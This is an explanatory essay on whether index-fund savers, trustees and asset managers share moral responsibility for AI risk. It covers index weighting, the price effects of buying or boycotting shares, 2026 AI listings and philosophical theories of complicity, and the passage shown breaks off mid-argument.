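# Whether index fund investors and universal owners share responsibility for AI risk

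## How much of the AI industry do index funds own, and who decides?

An index fund buys the securities in a published list, usually in proportion to their market value, instead of picking them. The best-known list is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large US companies. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate the business. Vanguard's exchange-traded S&P 500 fund alone held $1.04 trillion on 2 November 2026, according to a fund fact sheet, Pensions & Investments' *VOO* (2026). iShares, BlackRock's fund brand, reported $853 billion for its equivalent on 3 December, and State Street reported $797 billion at the end of October.

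Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are among the largest companies on that list. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft build AI models, and Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI. So almost anyone with an ordinary index fund owns part of the AI industry, and most of these people never chose the companies. Are they, the trustees who select the funds, or the firms that run them complicit in the dangers the companies create? Complicity means responsibility for taking part in, or knowingly contributing to, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Universal-owner theory, an idea from finance, adds that an investor with a slice of nearly the whole market bears the costs that one company imposes on the others, and so has a financial reason to restrain it.

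AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm through misuse, accident, loss of human control or social disruption. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who heads Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed it, as did the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Investors can therefore hardly claim that nobody in the industry had raised the risk. Others in the field disagree, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who dismissed fears of extinction.

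### How an index fund comes to own a company

Most large indexes weight companies by market value, counting only the shares that are free to trade. If those shares are worth *M* for one company and *T* for all the companies in the index, the company's weight is *M/T*. An index fund with *A* dollars invests *A* × *M/T* in that company.

Suppose an index contains two companies, one worth $80 billion and the other $20 billion. A fund with $10 million that tracks the index puts $8 million into the first and $2 million into the second. If the first company then doubles in price and the second stays the same, the first makes up $160 billion of the index's $180 billion, or 89%. The fund's holding in it also doubles, to $16 million out of $18 million, so the fund still matches the index without the manager trading. But new money is invested at the new weights, so 89 cents of the next dollar a saver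 pays in buys shares in the company whose price doubled.

A company's weight in an index fund can also fall with its share price. On 18 August 2026, Alphabet made up 5.49% of BlackRock's fund, according to the copy of its holdings in Equibles' *S&P 500*. By 30 October, Alphabet's weight in the index was 4.55%. Its share price had fallen by about a fifth in between, so index funds did not have to sell any shares for its weight to drop.

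The fraction of each company that the fund owns matters more for questions of ownership. It equals the fund's holding, *A* × *M/T*, divided by the company's value, *M*, which gives *A/T* for every company. An index fund therefore owns about the same fraction of Nvidia as of a supermarket chain, and its holdings don't reflect a view on AI, favorable or unfavorable.

Managers keep to these proportions because they sell funds that promise to match the index. BlackRock's S&P 500 fund returned 15.71% in the year to September 2026 against 15.74% for the index, a gap equal to its yearly fee of 0.03%. A manager who left out Nvidia would break that promise, and the fund's returns would drift from the index's. The industry measures this drift as tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of the gap between the two returns. The fund would keep the index's proportions even if that meant it was no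 longer legally "diversified", which its iShares description says could happen solely because some companies in the index have grown too large.

### The size of the stakes

The table shows the four companies' weights in the S&P 500 and the MSCI World index on 30 October 2026, and the dollar amounts those weights represent for a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks either index. The MSCI World index covers 1,248 large and mid-sized companies in 23 developed countries. The S&P 500 weights come from State Street and the MSCI World weights from MSCI (2026).

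| Company | S&P 500 weight | Dollars in a $100,000 S&P 500 fund | MSCI World weight | Dollars in a $100,000 world fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.59% | $7,590 | 5.25% | $5,250 |
| Microsoft | 5.94% | $5,940 | 4.11% | $4,110 |
| Alphabet (both share classes) | 4.55% | $4,550 | 3.28% | $3,280 |
| Meta | 2.08% | $2,080 | 1.51% | $1,510 |
| All four | 20.16% | $20,160 | 14.15% | $14,150 |

The S&P 500 saver owns about 37 shares of Nvidia, 11 of Microsoft, 16 of Alphabet and three of Meta. The Nvidia holding is roughly one 620-millionth of the company's freely traded stock. Putting the same amount in a world index fund would reduce these holdings only moderately, because US companies make up 73% of the world index.

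Four companies are a narrow definition of the AI industry. Amazon, which rents out computing power for AI, and Broadcom, which designs chips for it, would add another $5,990. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) counted 41 AI-related companies, which made up 48.68% of the index in October. That would be nearly half of the saver's money. However, the count includes eight electricity utilities, and few people would hold a utility responsible for what a model does. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet in the index, but in *It's a Concentrated World*, Carlson (2026) expected both to join, along with SpaceX.

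Published figures for the concentration of the whole index differ. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg 2026) reported in July 2026 that the ten largest stocks made up about 43% of the index, based on data from RBC Wealth Management. The funds' own holdings show a lower share. State Street's fund had 36.4% of its money in its ten largest holdings on 30 June, according to Equibles' *SPY · Spdr S&P 500 ETF Trust ETF*. Alphabet appears twice in such lists, so the ten largest holdings cover only nine companies, and the share for ten companies is somewhat higher. In BlackRock's fund, the ten largest companies made up 38.7% on 18 August. The ten largest lines of the index came to 37.3% on 30 October, and including a tenth company would have brought the total to at most 39.1%.

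The top ten companies' share of the index in autumn 2026 is therefore 37 to 39%, and Carlson's "almost 40%" in September was about right. RBC's figure may differ because it counted all shares instead of only the freely traded ones, but that is a guess. By any of these counts, the share has risen a lot since 2015, when Carlson puts it at 17%. Single companies have had larger weights in the past, though. AT&T was 9.1% of the index in June 1965, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants* (2026), and every company in that year's top ten later shrank to a much smaller weight.

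Vanguard's S&P 500 fund held 635.8 million Nvidia shares, worth $127.6 billion, on 31 July 2026. BlackRock's fund held 327.1 million on 18 August, and State Street's held 297.1 million on 30 October. Those holdings are about 2.7%, 1.4% and 1.3% of Nvidia's freely traded stock, as valued by MSCI, or 5.4% together. The BlackRock fund also owns 1.3 to 1.4% of each of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and the State Street fund owns 1.2 to 1.3%. Vanguard's share of those three should also be near 2.7%, by the *A/T* rule.

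These are single funds, and each firm runs many others. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism*, a paper on the political power of the three managers, puts their combined holding at more than 20% of the average S&P 500 company. If Nvidia is close to average, the three funds above hold only about a quarter of the Nvidia shares the firms control. The money belongs to clients, but the managers cast the votes that come with it. The clients also don't represent the public evenly. According to Carlson, the richest tenth of Americans own 87% of the stock market.

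### Who decides what

The investment chain from a saver to an AI company has up to five links, and the power to choose is divided among them in odd ways.

Savers decide whether to own shares at all and, within limits, which fund to use. Someone with a brokerage account can buy almost anything, but employers' plans offer only a short menu and a default. Funds that leave out AI companies are hard to find, and the closest substitutes still hold some of them. ProShares runs a version of the S&P 500 without the information technology sector, which removes Nvidia and Microsoft. Alphabet and Meta stay because S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) classifies them as communication services. They made up 7.2% and 3.3% of the fund on 19 November 2026, larger shares than in the full index. Someone who moved $100,000 into the fund would cut their holdings in the four companies from about $20,200 to $10,500 but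 would own considerably more Alphabet. The fund had $366 million in it. Spreading money over several funds may not help either. Atefi (2026), in *The illusion of diversification in an AI-obsessed market*, points out that the same companies can be among the largest holdings of funds with quite different labels.

Many savers invest through an asset owner, an institution such as a pension fund that holds the money and hires managers to run it. The trustees, or the committee in charge of an employer's plan, are fiduciaries, legally required to act in the interests of the people whose money they hold. They choose the manager, the index, the menu of funds and the default option. A large asset owner can also order a portfolio that excludes investments it chooses, or keep the voting rights. Members of a traditional pension fund usually have no say in these decisions.

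An asset manager has little control over what an existing index fund holds but a lot over how it votes. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* stresses that a manager who tracks an index cannot sell a company that behaves badly, and so has to influence it through votes and private meetings. Low fees leave no budget to study every ballot at thousands of companies. Managers therefore write general guidelines, rely on the two firms that dominate the market for voting advice, and tend to side with management in disputes. BlackRock now lets some investors express their own views on votes, and its S&P 500 fund is eligible.

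Index providers receive much less attention, yet they decide which companies the funds must buy. A committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices selects the members of the S&P 500 under published rules, with some discretion. Equibles, which scores companies against those rules, found in August 2026 that 141 existing members no longer met the entry tests. In the first quarter of 2026, the committee's additions included Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, and three makers of optical networking parts, Ciena, Lumentum and Coherent. Every fund that copies the index then bought them. Seth Hickle, an investment officer whom Greenberg interviewed, says the investor accepts whatever the committee decides, at whatever weight and price.

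Share prices, not the committee, determine the weights, and active investors set those prices by judging what companies such as Nvidia are worth. If everyone indexed, nobody would make that judgment. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* cites an estimate that around a third of money in shares is passively managed, and describes passive investors as free-riding on the research of active investors.

Executives and directors decide what a company builds and how carefully. Shareholders elect the directors, though at Alphabet and Meta the founders hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else.

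No one in the chain ever has to decide whether this saver's $7,590 should go into Nvidia. The saver picked a fund, the employer picked a menu of funds, the manager promised to copy a list of stocks, a committee wrote the list, and traders set the amount. Each can truthfully say that someone else made the choice. Whether that excuses all of them depends on what they are accused of.

### Four senses of responsibility

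"Responsible" can mean at least four things, and arguments about investors often slide from one to another.

- *Having caused something.* A person's act helped to bring about a harm, or made it more likely. This is a claim about fact and implies no fault.
- *Being to blame.* The person did wrong, and either knew what they were doing or should have known. They also had a reasonable alternative.
- *Owing repair.* The person has to compensate the victims or help to put things right. Someone can owe this without being to blame, for instance because they profited from the wrong.
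- *Having a duty to act now.* The person ought to help prevent or reduce a harm, perhaps because they hold power over its source or took on a role that requires it. This sense looks forward and needs no past wrongdoing.

If a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a parked one, the driver has caused the damage and may have to pay for it, despite not being to blame. A passer-by with a phone caused nothing and owes no compensation, but should call an ambulance if someone is hurt.

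Different kinds of responsibility can likewise fall on different investors. A saver who has never heard of Nvidia is hard to blame, whatever the fund holds. An asset manager that votes a fifth of a company's shares may have a duty to use them well even if its purchases never sped up an AI project. The worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so there is no damage from them to repair yet, and the duty to act now matters more than it would in a case about past pollution. People can still be blamed before a disaster happens, because exposing others to serious danger can be wrong even if they come through unhurt.

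## Does holding an AI company through an index fund help it build AI?

Most people who buy Nvidia shares buy them from other investors, so none of the money goes to Nvidia. Index funds buy the same way. When a saver puts $100,000 into an S&P 500 fund, about $7,590 goes to people selling Nvidia stock, so it isn't obvious that the saver has affected Nvidia.

Economists call this trade between investors the secondary market. In the primary market, a company sells new shares or bonds and keeps the proceeds. Buying in the secondary market can still help a company indirectly, by raising its share price. A company that sells 10 million new shares gets $1.1 billion if the price is $110 and $1 billion if it is $100. A higher price also lets a company use fewer shares when it pays employees or buys a smaller company with stock. Paying an engineer $500,000 in stock takes 5,000 shares at $100 each but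 2,500 at $200, which leaves more of the company for its existing owners.

A higher share price usually means a lower cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require for holding the company's shares. Managers are supposed to approve a project only if they expect it to earn more than that. If the required return falls from 10% to 9%, a data centre expected to earn 9.5% becomes worth building.

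How much buying shares through an index fund helps a company build AI depends on how far the purchase moves the share price and whether the company needs investors' money. Economists disagree widely about how much purchases move prices.

### What it costs a company when investors refuse to own it

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* how a group of companies' cost of capital changes when some investors exclude them on ethical grounds. The price of the excluded shares has to fall enough for other investors to buy them, which raises those companies' cost of capital. The size of the increase depends on how much money the excluders have, how much of the market they exclude, and how closely the excluded companies' returns follow other companies' returns.

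A textbook model, in which investors weigh average return against variance, gives a formula with the same ingredients:

rise in cost of capital ≈ *p* × *v* × *d* × *e*/(1 − *e*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *e* is the excluders' share of all the money in the market, *d* is the excluded companies' share of market value, *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and the rest of the market's, *p* is the extra yearly return that shares pay over safe assets, and *v* is the variance of the excluded companies' returns divided by the variance of the market's. If the two groups of shares were perfectly correlated (*ρ* = 1), the effect would be zero, because the remaining investors would swap one group for the other without asking for a discount.

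By Berk and van Binsbergen's count, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and exclude about a quarter of companies. Because the returns of excluded companies are very highly correlated with those of other companies, the exclusion raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. The formula gives the same answer with a 6% premium, equal variances and a correlation of 0.925. Berk said in a Stanford GSB interview, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, that even a trade group's generous count of ethical investors produces a rise of only 8 basis points. Investors who exclude these companies would need to hold over 80% of the market to have an effect that companies would notice. At 80%, the formula puts the rise at 0.87 of a percentage point.

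Berk and van Binsbergen also studied companies that entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks, and found little effect on share prices. This supports the calculation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing a company from the S&P 500, because far more money tracks that index.

AI companies probably fit the model's baseline less well than the average excluded company, because their shares are volatile and don't follow the rest of the market as closely. Suppose their variance is twice the market's and the correlation is only 0.8. If investors with 2% of the market refused to hold Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the four companies' cost of capital would rise by about 1.8 basis points. If investors with a fifth of the market refused, roughly the share that the three big managers hold for clients, the rise would be 22 basis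 points, which is still less than a quarter of a percentage point. The variance and correlation are guesses, and nobody has organised a boycott on that scale.

### Why other economists find much larger price effects

In standard models of the stock market, prices barely respond to who is buying. *Macro Finance in Inelastic Markets* (Koijen 2022) gives the example of a sovereign wealth fund that buys 10% of the US market, which in these models would raise prices by less than 1%.

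Gabaix and Koijen (2021), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, think this is wrong by a factor of about 100. They estimate that when an investor sells $1 of bonds and buys $1 of shares, the total value of the stock market rises by about $5, with a range from $3 to $8. This happens because many institutions follow fixed rules. Suppose a single fund owns all the shares in a market, worth $80, plus $20 of bonds, and has a mandate to keep 80% of its money in shares. A saver then moves $1 of bonds into the fund. The fund now has $21 of bonds and has to buy shares to get back to 80%, but nobody else has any to sell. The price has to rise until the shares are worth $84, which is 80% of the new $105 total, so moving $1 into the fund has added $4 to the value of the market.

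Real markets have sellers, so Gabaix and Koijen had to measure the effect. This is hard because good news can raise prices and attract buyers at the same time. They estimated how prices respond to changes in demand that were specific to individual large institutions or sectors, such as one group of funds buying more when similar groups didn't. They found a multiple of around five using two different sources of data. The US data run from 1993 to 2018, according to Chicago Booth's *Why are financial markets so volatile*, so they end before the AI boom.

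The two pairs of economists disagree mostly because they ask about different trades. An investor who sells Nvidia can buy another company's shares, and in Berk and van Binsbergen's model the remaining investors readily buy the Nvidia shares and sell the others. Someone who moves from bonds into shares needs other investors to give up shares, which have no close substitute. The economists also make different assumptions about other investors. Berk and van Binsbergen let them trade freely whenever a price looks attractive, whereas Gabaix and Koijen argue that mandates stop many of them from doing so. An index fund is an extreme case because it never sells a share for being too expensive.

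For a single company, the estimated effect is somewhere in between. Recent estimates that Gabaix and Koijen cite imply that buying $1 of a company's shares adds about $1 to its market value. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, reached a similar figure from how buy and sell orders move prices. For whole groups of similar shares, such as those of small companies, buying $1 of shares again adds around $5. AI shares may behave like such a group.

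A simple way to convert a change in share price into a change in the cost of capital is to treat the price as next year's payout divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the growth rate of the payout. The table assumes that *r* − *g* is 3% and that investors with 2% of the market sell AI shares and buy others. Its last column applies the result to the $650 billion that the large technology companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Conversation's *When AI Giants Go Public* (2026).

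| How far prices respond | Fall in AI share prices | Rise in cost of capital | Extra yearly return needed on $650 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's baseline | 0.15% | 0.44 basis points | $29 million |
| $1 of value for each $1 sold | 2% | 6 basis points | $0.4 billion |
| $5 of value for each $1 sold | 10% | 33 basis points | $2.2 billion |

The price effects in the table differ by a factor of nearly 70, but even the largest adds only a third of a percentage point to the return a project must earn. Nobody can predict an AI data centre's return nearly that precisely. But in a much larger boycott, if investors with a fifth of the market sold and prices also fell by a fifth, the required return would rise by about 0.75 of a percentage point, and some projects would probably stop.

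By any of these estimates, one saver's effect is tiny. At Gabaix and Koijen's multiple, someone who moves $100,000 from bonds into an S&P 500 fund would add $500,000 to the value of US shares. If that gain is spread in proportion to the index, Nvidia's market value rises by about $38,000. If Nvidia gave its staff new shares worth 1% of the company that year, the higher price would save it about $380. Under some moral theories, people can be complicit without affecting the outcome, but any claim that a saver helped cause it has to be based on sums of this size.

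Many savers move to an index fund from an actively managed fund, so they bring no new money into the market. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng argue that this switch still affects share prices. In their theory, money that moves into index funds raises the prices of the largest companies the most, because betting against a very large overpriced company is so risky that few investors will correct the price. They also found that the largest companies in the S&P 500 had the highest returns after money flowed into funds that track it. So index investing may slightly favour the big AI companies, even though an index fund buys the same fraction of every company.

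### Companies that spend their own profits

A share price matters most to a company that has to keep selling shares. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta fund much of their AI spending from profits on chips, software and advertising. They can build a data centre without raising money from investors, and a lower share price wouldn't take away the cash.

A high share price is a drawback for some profitable companies. Gabaix and Koijen note that US companies have recently spent about as much on share buybacks as on dividends. A company that buys back more shares than it issues gets fewer shares for its money when the price is high. A high price makes stock pay more attractive to engineers, but much of the benefit goes to the other shareholders, who keep a larger part of the company.

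Index funds also give company managers no particular reason to choose AI, because the funds would hold the same stake in Alphabet if it spent its profits on something else.

Borrowing is an exception. Some large technology companies have issued bonds specifically to build data centres, and a bond fund that buys them at issue lends the companies money directly. Bond indexes usually weight companies by how much debt they have, so a company that borrows more becomes a larger part of the fund. Savers who hold both share and bond funds may therefore do more to finance AI through their bond funds than through their share funds.

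### New listings

AI developers that lose money are in a different position. They need outside money because their revenue, though very large, isn't keeping up with their spending (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic files for its IPO*). Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, put Anthropic's losses for the year at over $80 billion. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and it receives the money if the shares are new.

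SpaceX was the first to list, on 12 June 2026, and was due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, according to Maine Mirror's *SpaceX added to Nasdaq 100, set for passive fund boost*. It had already absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so anyone who buys SpaceX shares also buys a stake in an AI laboratory. The Nasdaq-100 contains 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. New companies used to wait months for a place, but Nasdaq now admits the largest after 15 trading days. In May, The Conversation reported that S&P Dow Jones Indices was consulting on similar changes for very large companies, including an exemption from its profitability test. That exemption would matter a great deal to AI developers with heavy losses.

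Anthropic followed in November, selling shares at $83 each, above the expected range, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*. Trading began on 19 November. Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* that it was the largest IPO in history, ahead of SpaceX's. Anthropic will enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. OpenAI remains unlisted. In June it announced that it had filed confidentially for an IPO but hadn't decided on timing, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

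More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion follow the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates that they will have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic stock. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that JPMorgan expects over $12 billion. Parekh compares the funds to geese force-fed for foie gras, because they have to buy the stock regardless of its price.

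Even these purchases don't pay Anthropic. The company sold its shares in November, and the Nasdaq-100 funds will buy theirs a month later from existing shareholders. At the 3 December closing price of $121.04, the funds would pay 46% more than investors paid at the IPO, and those investors would keep the difference. Index funds may also buy from insiders later. The Nasdaq-100 counts only tradable shares, so SpaceX began at about 1.3% of the index instead of the 3 to 4% its size would suggest, an investment officer told Greenberg. A company's weight grows when early investors and employees become free to sell, and the funds then have to buy more.

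The company benefits from investors' expectations. Investors who know that index funds must buy within weeks may pay more at the IPO, and venture capitalists may put more into a young company if they expect to sell it to the public later. But Anthropic's investors couldn't count on this. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the shares closed below $83 as late as 25 November, before rising by nearly half in six trading days.

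MarketWatch puts Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion. On the rough assumption that each dollar of index buying adds a dollar of value, $12 billion of purchases would raise the share price by 0.8%. If Anthropic then sold $50 billion of new shares, it would receive about $400 million extra. That is far more than any effect of ordinary index buying on Alphabet or Meta, but it is half a percent of what Anthropic lost this year.

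Berk and van Binsbergen say that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little, because plenty of other investors will step in. AI companies' fundraising before they listed suggests that others would have supplied the money if index funds hadn't existed. Private AI companies raised $226 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to The Conversation, including $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. Most of it came from venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and technology companies, which, unlike index funds, chose to invest in these companies.

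But the argument gets weaker as the sums grow. Nate Elliott, an analyst whom O'Brien quotes, thinks OpenAI has few other places to find the capital it needs. If he is right, public markets affect how fast the company can expand, and they can supply so much capital partly because ordinary funds are willing to buy. The Conversation's article raises the question of whether savers should get a way to opt out before such listings happen, though it is already too late to do this for SpaceX and Anthropic.

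### Could a saver choose investments that slow AI down?

Someone who thinks that slower AI development would be safer could use these channels to rank investments. Buying shares directly from an AI developer, or bonds that pay for data centres, does the most to speed up development. Buying an S&P 500 fund does much less. Funds of small companies or European companies hold less of the AI industry, although a European fund usually holds a lot of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for advanced chips. Government bonds and housing have little connection with AI.

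Some purchases might even slow AI development by raising the price of things AI developers need. Gallium, germanium and indium are mostly extracted as by-products of other metals, so their supply doesn't rise much when their price does. An investor who stored the physical metal would leave less for chipmakers. Similarly, buying land that suits a data centre and keeping it as farmland would leave fewer sites for AI companies. Buying bitcoin might also slow AI development, because a higher bitcoin price leads bitcoin miners to use more of the electricity and computing sites that AI companies want.

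Further down this list, it becomes less certain whether an investment would slow AI or speed it up. Buying shares in a mining company has the opposite effect to hoarding metal, because it helps the company produce more. Buying copper could encourage miners to dig up more copper and, with it, more of the scarce by-products. Bitcoin miners who spend heavily on hardware might help pay for new chip factories. The ranking also depends on the assumptions that computing power limits AI progress and that slower progress is safer, and it doesn't account for the risk to retirement savings invested in gallium. Leaving out new share issues and data-centre bonds has the clearest effect for the least effort, but ordinary index funds don't offer that option.

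### The political effect of owning AI shares

Index funds could help AI companies politically, even if the funds don't affect share prices. Lee (2026), in *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble*, argues that politicians find it hard to regulate about a dozen large technology companies because Americans' retirement savings depend so heavily on them. (A 401(k) is a retirement account that US employers offer.) A rule that lowered the companies' value would also lower voters' savings.

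If a strict AI law cut the value of Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta by a fifth, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose about $4,000. Savers would notice that loss on their next account statement, which would not show the reduced chance of disaster. Governments might therefore hesitate to pass a law that most people would want if they weighed all its harms and benefits.

The argument is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, pension funds would own a lot of these companies even without index funds, because those companies make up a fifth of the S&P 500 and a typical active fund's holdings can't differ much from the market's. Second, most shares belong to a wealthy minority, so many voters have little to lose. Politicians may worry more about rich donors or a general market crash than about the average retirement account. Researchers could test Lee's claim by checking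 whether legislators whose constituents own more shares vote against technology regulation more often, after controlling for party and local industry.

If Lee is right, selling the shares is a poor remedy, because the buyer has the same reason to oppose the law. A saver who keeps the fund can still tell a legislator that they would accept the $4,000 loss.

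## Can a saver be complicit through a stake too small to matter?

On a high estimate, a saver who moves $100,000 from bonds into an S&P 500 fund might save Nvidia about $380. If a reckless AI project later killed millions of people, it would have gone ahead without that saver's money. But every other saver could say the same, and together they own a large part of the industry. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether someone can share in a wrong without changing what happens, usually using polluters, voters and shoppers as examples.

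A person can be complicit only in someone else's wrongdoing. Suppose that at least one large AI company is wronging people by exposing them to a serious danger without adequate precautions. Experts dispute how large the danger is, which weakens any case for blaming people who merely invested.

### Taking part in a joint project

*Complicity* (Kutz 2000) opens with everyday connections to distant harms, such as owning stock in a company that does business in a country that jails dissenters. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz rejects two common-sense assumptions: that people are responsible for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled it. His main counterexample is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not. If each airman were responsible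 only for the difference he made, none of them would be responsible for the destruction.

Kutz instead holds people accountable for what they join. Someone joins a project by acting with the intention of doing their part in it, as long as their idea of the project overlaps enough with the other participants'. They don't have to want it to succeed, so an employee who cares only about her salary still takes part in her employer's business. They also don't have to know the details. *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (Smith, 2014) gives the example of two men who agree to paint a house, one of whom secretly buys stolen paint. Other philosophers of joint action would clear his partner. Kutz's theory implicates the partner, because he chose to extend what he could do by working with someone else and took the risk of what that person would do.

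Kutz himself applied the theory to shareholders, in a passage that Smith quotes. Kutz thinks they do nothing wrong by buying stock, so they are not to blame for what the company does. But he thinks they owe compensation for its accidents when it cannot pay, in proportion to their holdings. Under present law, shareholders can lose only what they invested. If Nvidia caused $1 trillion of damage that it couldn't pay for, the saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would owe roughly $1,600 under Kutz's rule. In *Does Control Make a Difference?*, Crowe (2012) examines three kinds of moral argument for making shareholders liable. He concludes that they justify liability for at least some shareholders, but not unlimited liability for all of them in proportion to their shares.

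On Kutz's theory, index savers can't defend themselves just by saying that they wanted a market return, not AI development, because an employee who only wants a salary can still be complicit. They need the stronger claim that they never thought of themselves as doing part of Nvidia's work when they bought the fund. This is true of most index savers, whose plan would be the same if Nvidia dropped out of the index. A chip designer, by contrast, knows that her work goes into a chip.

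Smith argues that Kutz misapplied his own theory. People who buy an index fund cannot exclude individual companies, and trustees chose the fund for many of them. Where the law makes people save through a state fund, she compares their position to duress. She also denies that shareholders own the company in the relevant sense, because they own only shares, which carry limited rights, and the directors must act for the corporation as a whole. By her rough guess, fewer than a quarter of investors ever try to evaluate a company's plans.

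She proposes instead that the collective activity savers take part in is the stock market. The market rewards profits however a company earned them, so savers are responsible for any gains they receive from wrongdoing, but not for the wrongdoing itself. This proposal is less convincing than her criticism of Kutz. She describes the market's collective purpose as providing an orderly place to trade shares, but savers want a pension, and few think of themselves as contributing to that purpose either.

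Kutz's theory probably doesn't make an ordinary index saver a participant in building AI. It does apply to someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the IPO to help the company grow. *Complicity* (2000) has a separate chapter on people who aid a wrong without meaning to promote it, and on harms such as pollution that many people cause without a common plan. An index saver is much more like these people than like the airmen who bombed Dresden.

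Some writers on the ethics of investing argue that shareholders share responsibility for what a company does because it acts on their behalf. The company's founders appoint a board to act for them, and everyone who later buys shares takes over the founders' position. Shareholders are therefore responsible even if they gave the company no money and made no profit. Bondholders are less responsible because they only have a contract with the company. This would make a share fund morally worse than a bond fund, although the bond fund may do more to pay for data centres.

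The argument works better for a founder's heir than for an index saver, because the saver's fund is the legal shareholder and its manager votes on the directors. If anyone has authorised Nvidia's board to act, it is the manager, whom the saver authorised only to track an index.

### Degrees of contribution

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that complicity requires a contribution, not a shared project. To be complicit, a person must voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong. They must also know that it contributes and that the main act is wrong, or be at fault for not knowing, but they don't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. In a summary of the book, Lepora and Goodin exclude involvement that has no causal effect, such as pardoning a wrong that is already over. They grade contributions by how close they are to the wrong, how easily someone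 could reverse them and how often they occur. Official tests of an investor's link to harm use similar distinctions.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their measure of blame as a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

Here *B* is the badness of the main wrong, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the person's responsibility for contributing, which depends on how freely they acted and how much they knew. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an *R* of zero and so bears no blame.

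*R* is close to zero for a pension member whose employer enrolled them automatically and who has never seen a list of the fund's holdings. It rises once a saver sees what the fund holds. *Owning My Sin Premium*, a post on a personal-finance forum, is by an investor who had always enjoyed how index investing left responsibility "delightfully diluted". Then he read a list of his funds' holdings and found tobacco and arms companies. He kept the funds, partly out of inertia and partly because those shares raised his returns. He can no longer plead ignorance, and neither can an index saver who has read about the dangers of AI and knows that a fifth of the fund is in four technology companies.

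For that informed saver, *S* is still zero, so any blame must come from *R* × *B* × *C*. The contribution (*C*) is tiny, but the possible wrong (*B*) is enormous. If badness has a maximum, like a mark out of ten, the product is practically zero, but if badness grows with the number of deaths, the product might be large enough to matter. The formula therefore can't settle whether the saver is to blame until someone decides how to weigh a tiny contribution to a vast harm.

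The second half of the formula doesn't include *C*, so someone who buys a single share because they hope the company wins the AI race, whatever the danger to others, gets as much blame from that half as a billionaire with the same hope. This seems right if blame partly measures a person's attitude. But it also means two savers with identical funds can get different amounts of blame because only one of them has that hope.

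A stricter view counts someone as contributing only if the outcome would have been different without them. On that view, no individual saver is complicit in AI development unless they tipped some decision. But the view would also clear each of five people who push a car over a cliff when three would have been enough. Tiefensee's *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference* avoids this result by using an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, that a cause only has to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that would be enough to produce the outcome. Each pusher belongs to a group of three that could have pushed the car over, so each is a cause.

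By this test, an investor who bought new shares from Anthropic helped cause whatever the company does with the money, even if other buyers were ready to take the shares. An index fund that buys the same shares from another investor a month later gives the company no money, so it is a cause only through its slight effect on the share price. The two investors therefore differ even under an account designed to include people who make no difference.

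### A share of 0.11 lives

Suppose that shareholders acting together could reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. Someone with $100,000 in a stock market worth $70 trillion owns one part in 700 million, so their proportional share of the benefit is about 0.11 lives. The one percentage point is only an assumption, but if the result were sound, joining the effort would be like having a one-in-nine chance of saving a stranger's life. Most people would give up an afternoon for that chance.

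The calculation divides a joint achievement equally among the people who produce it. In Carter's version in *Dilemmas*, two friends who save 100 lives together each take credit for 50. Derek Parfit rejected this method in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Chappell (2021) discusses it in *Parfit's Ethics* as the "share-of-the-total" view, alongside other errors Parfit identified, such as ignoring very small chances.

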